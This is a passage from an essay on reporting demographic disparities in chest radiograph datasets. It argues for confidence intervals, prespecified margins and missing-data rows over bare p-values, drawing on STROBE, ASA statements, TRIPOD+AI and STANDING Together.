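The row on missing values is needed because many images belong to neither group. About 1.5% of them carry the fracture label. If all these images had come from Black patients, the prevalence for Black patients would rise to about 1.2%, the difference would fall to about 0.8 points and the ratio to about 1.6. Both estimates would still exceed the margin, even though the assumption is extreme, since many of these patients have a known race that is neither Black nor White. An auditor with access to the records should list unknown race separately.

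Two other rows are weaker than they would be in a real audit. The design effect assumes a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient, but an auditor with the records could resample patients instead. The margin was also chosen after the figures were known, whereas a real auditor has to choose it beforehand. The unfinished row on strata is still worth printing so that readers know age might account for some of the gap.

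The entry also helps with the next step, which is to reread images for missed labels. If missed labels on Black patients' images explained the whole gap, radiologists who reread 1,000 of those patients' unlabelled images would expect to find about 12 fractures.

### The one-line version

Many papers would report only "Fracture label by race: p < 0.001." Readers could not tell from this which group has the label more often, or by how much. If images are treated as independent, any gap of more than about 0.2 percentage points in either direction would give p < 0.001 with groups of this size. The 0.42-point gap in fracture labels between men and women would give the same result, as would the gap of almost 10 points in "No Finding" between Black and White patients.

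The line also omits the number of images, the share with unknown race, how the auditor handled uncertain labels, and any correction for repeated images. The reader cannot tell whether the auditor compared patients of similar age, or whether a gap of this size would change anyone's decision.

### Published guidance

Medical papers usually begin their results with a table of patients' characteristics, often with a column of p-values comparing the groups. CSTAT (2025), a statistics centre at Michigan State University, calls these tests common but controversial. The EQUATOR Network, which publishes reporting guidelines for health research, advises against them in its guidance on STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. *14a. Descriptive data* states that "significance tests should be avoided in descriptive tables". It adds that p-values are a poor way to choose which confounders to adjust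 for, since even a small difference in a confounder can matter if that confounder strongly affects the outcome.

The same page advises against using confidence intervals to describe how much patients' characteristics vary. That advice doesn't apply to the intervals in the specimen, which describe the uncertainty of an estimate. In an audit, the main result is the gap between groups, and item 16a of the EQUATOR Network's *The STROBE reporting checklist* calls for main results to include a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. Under the checklist, researchers should also report the number of participants with missing data for each variable, but they need only "consider" giving absolute figures alongside relative risks. Dewidar and colleagues' *Improving the reporting on health equity in observational research (STROBE-Equity)* added ten items on equity to STROBE in September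 2025.

The American Statistical Association's 2016 position paper, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), sets out six principles. One is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, since even a trivial effect becomes significant in a large enough sample. Another is that scientific conclusions and policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

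The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) set up its 2021 task force in response to a 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals. The editorial had recommended that researchers stop using "p < 0.05" and "statistically significant" altogether, and readers might have mistaken this for official policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values and significance tests as "important tools that should not be abandoned". It also accepts that they do not necessarily measure practical significance, so it agrees with the 2016 statement on the point that matters most for a large audit, although people sometimes describe it as a reversal. Matthews (2026), who reviewed the decade since the 2016 statement, mentions no ASA statement after 2021.

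More recent guidelines deal directly with medical AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should say whether they processed the data and assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, and report the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. When describing the participants, they should "report any differences across key demographic groups". Read literally, this covers every variable in a large dataset, and a researcher could try to satisfy it with a column of p-values.

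The STANDING Together recommendations concern the datasets themselves. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, present 18 recommendations for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. Several correspond to rows in the specimen:

- Documentation should explain how to tell individuals apart, particularly when some have several records.
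- It should give the proportion of people whose attributes appear as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and describe any differences between groups in missing data.
- It should point out labels at high risk of bias, such as those that use a proxy.
- Developers should name the groups at risk before testing a model, then report its performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty.

Neither TRIPOD+AI nor STANDING Together requires a significance test or specifies how large a difference must be to matter. Alderman and colleagues leave developers and auditors to decide whether a disparity warrants further investigation. The ASA task force offers the most useful principle for that decision. Discussing thresholds in general, it advised people who need one to base it on the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision, and an auditor should choose a margin the same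 way.

### The case for keeping p-values

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, whom Matthews quotes, doubts that researchers could or should give up p-values, calling them "just too familiar and useful". In an audit, p-values might be useful for screening many labels, for checking small groups and for legal claims.

An auditor with hundreds of labels cannot investigate them all, and p-values offer a quick way to make a shortlist. Wang and Long (2022), in *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research*, recommend controlling the false discovery rate when there are many tests. This is the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. In the standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg devised, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

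kth p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m.

The auditor then flags the first k labels. For the five radiograph comparisons, the largest p-value is 0.009, below its limit of 0.05, so the procedure flags all five, including the sex difference in CheXpert, which has a ratio of 1.03. The procedure guards against flagging labels with exactly equal prevalence, but a large hospital dataset contains hardly any such labels.

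According to Matthews, the most widely cited recent proposal is to lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. This does not solve the problem either, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant at any fixed threshold once the dataset is large enough.

Confidence limits make a better shortlist than p-values. The auditor can rank labels by the limit of the ratio's interval that is closer to 1, which is the smallest disparity in the interval. Among the five comparisons, ranking by p-value puts "No Finding" by race in MIMIC-CXR first. Ranking by the ratio's lower limit puts fracture by race in MIMIC-CXR first (2.43), fracture by race in CheXpert second (1.62) and "No Finding" by race third (1.27). The auditor can widen the intervals to allow for the number of labels. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 labels, the interval for the specimen's difference would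 run from 0.99 to 1.49 points, still above the margin. An auditor who still screens with p-values should follow Wasserstein and Lazar and disclose every test, not only those that produced a finding.

Small groups provide a stronger argument for reporting p-values, because a p-value can help an auditor avoid treating a chance gap as a disparity. Suppose that 3 of 60 patients in a small group have a label (5.0%), compared with 2.0% of a group so large that its sampling error is negligible. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is too weak to support a firm conclusion. But an exact 95% interval for the small group runs from 1.0% to 13.9%, so the label could be anywhere from half as common to seven times as common as in the large group. The p-value alone doesn't show this range. The usual formula for the interval is unsuitable here because it gives an impossible lower limit of −0.5%.

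Lawyers may also need a p-value, because in some US courts statistical significance can be enough at the first stage of a discrimination claim, as in *Jones v. City of Boston*. An auditor who expects a report to be evidence in a similar case has good reason to include the p-value in the last row of the template, calculated with a correction for repeated records. The other rows are still necessary because a court may ask how large the gap is, as the judges did in *Waisome v. Port Authority*, and a p-value does not measure that.
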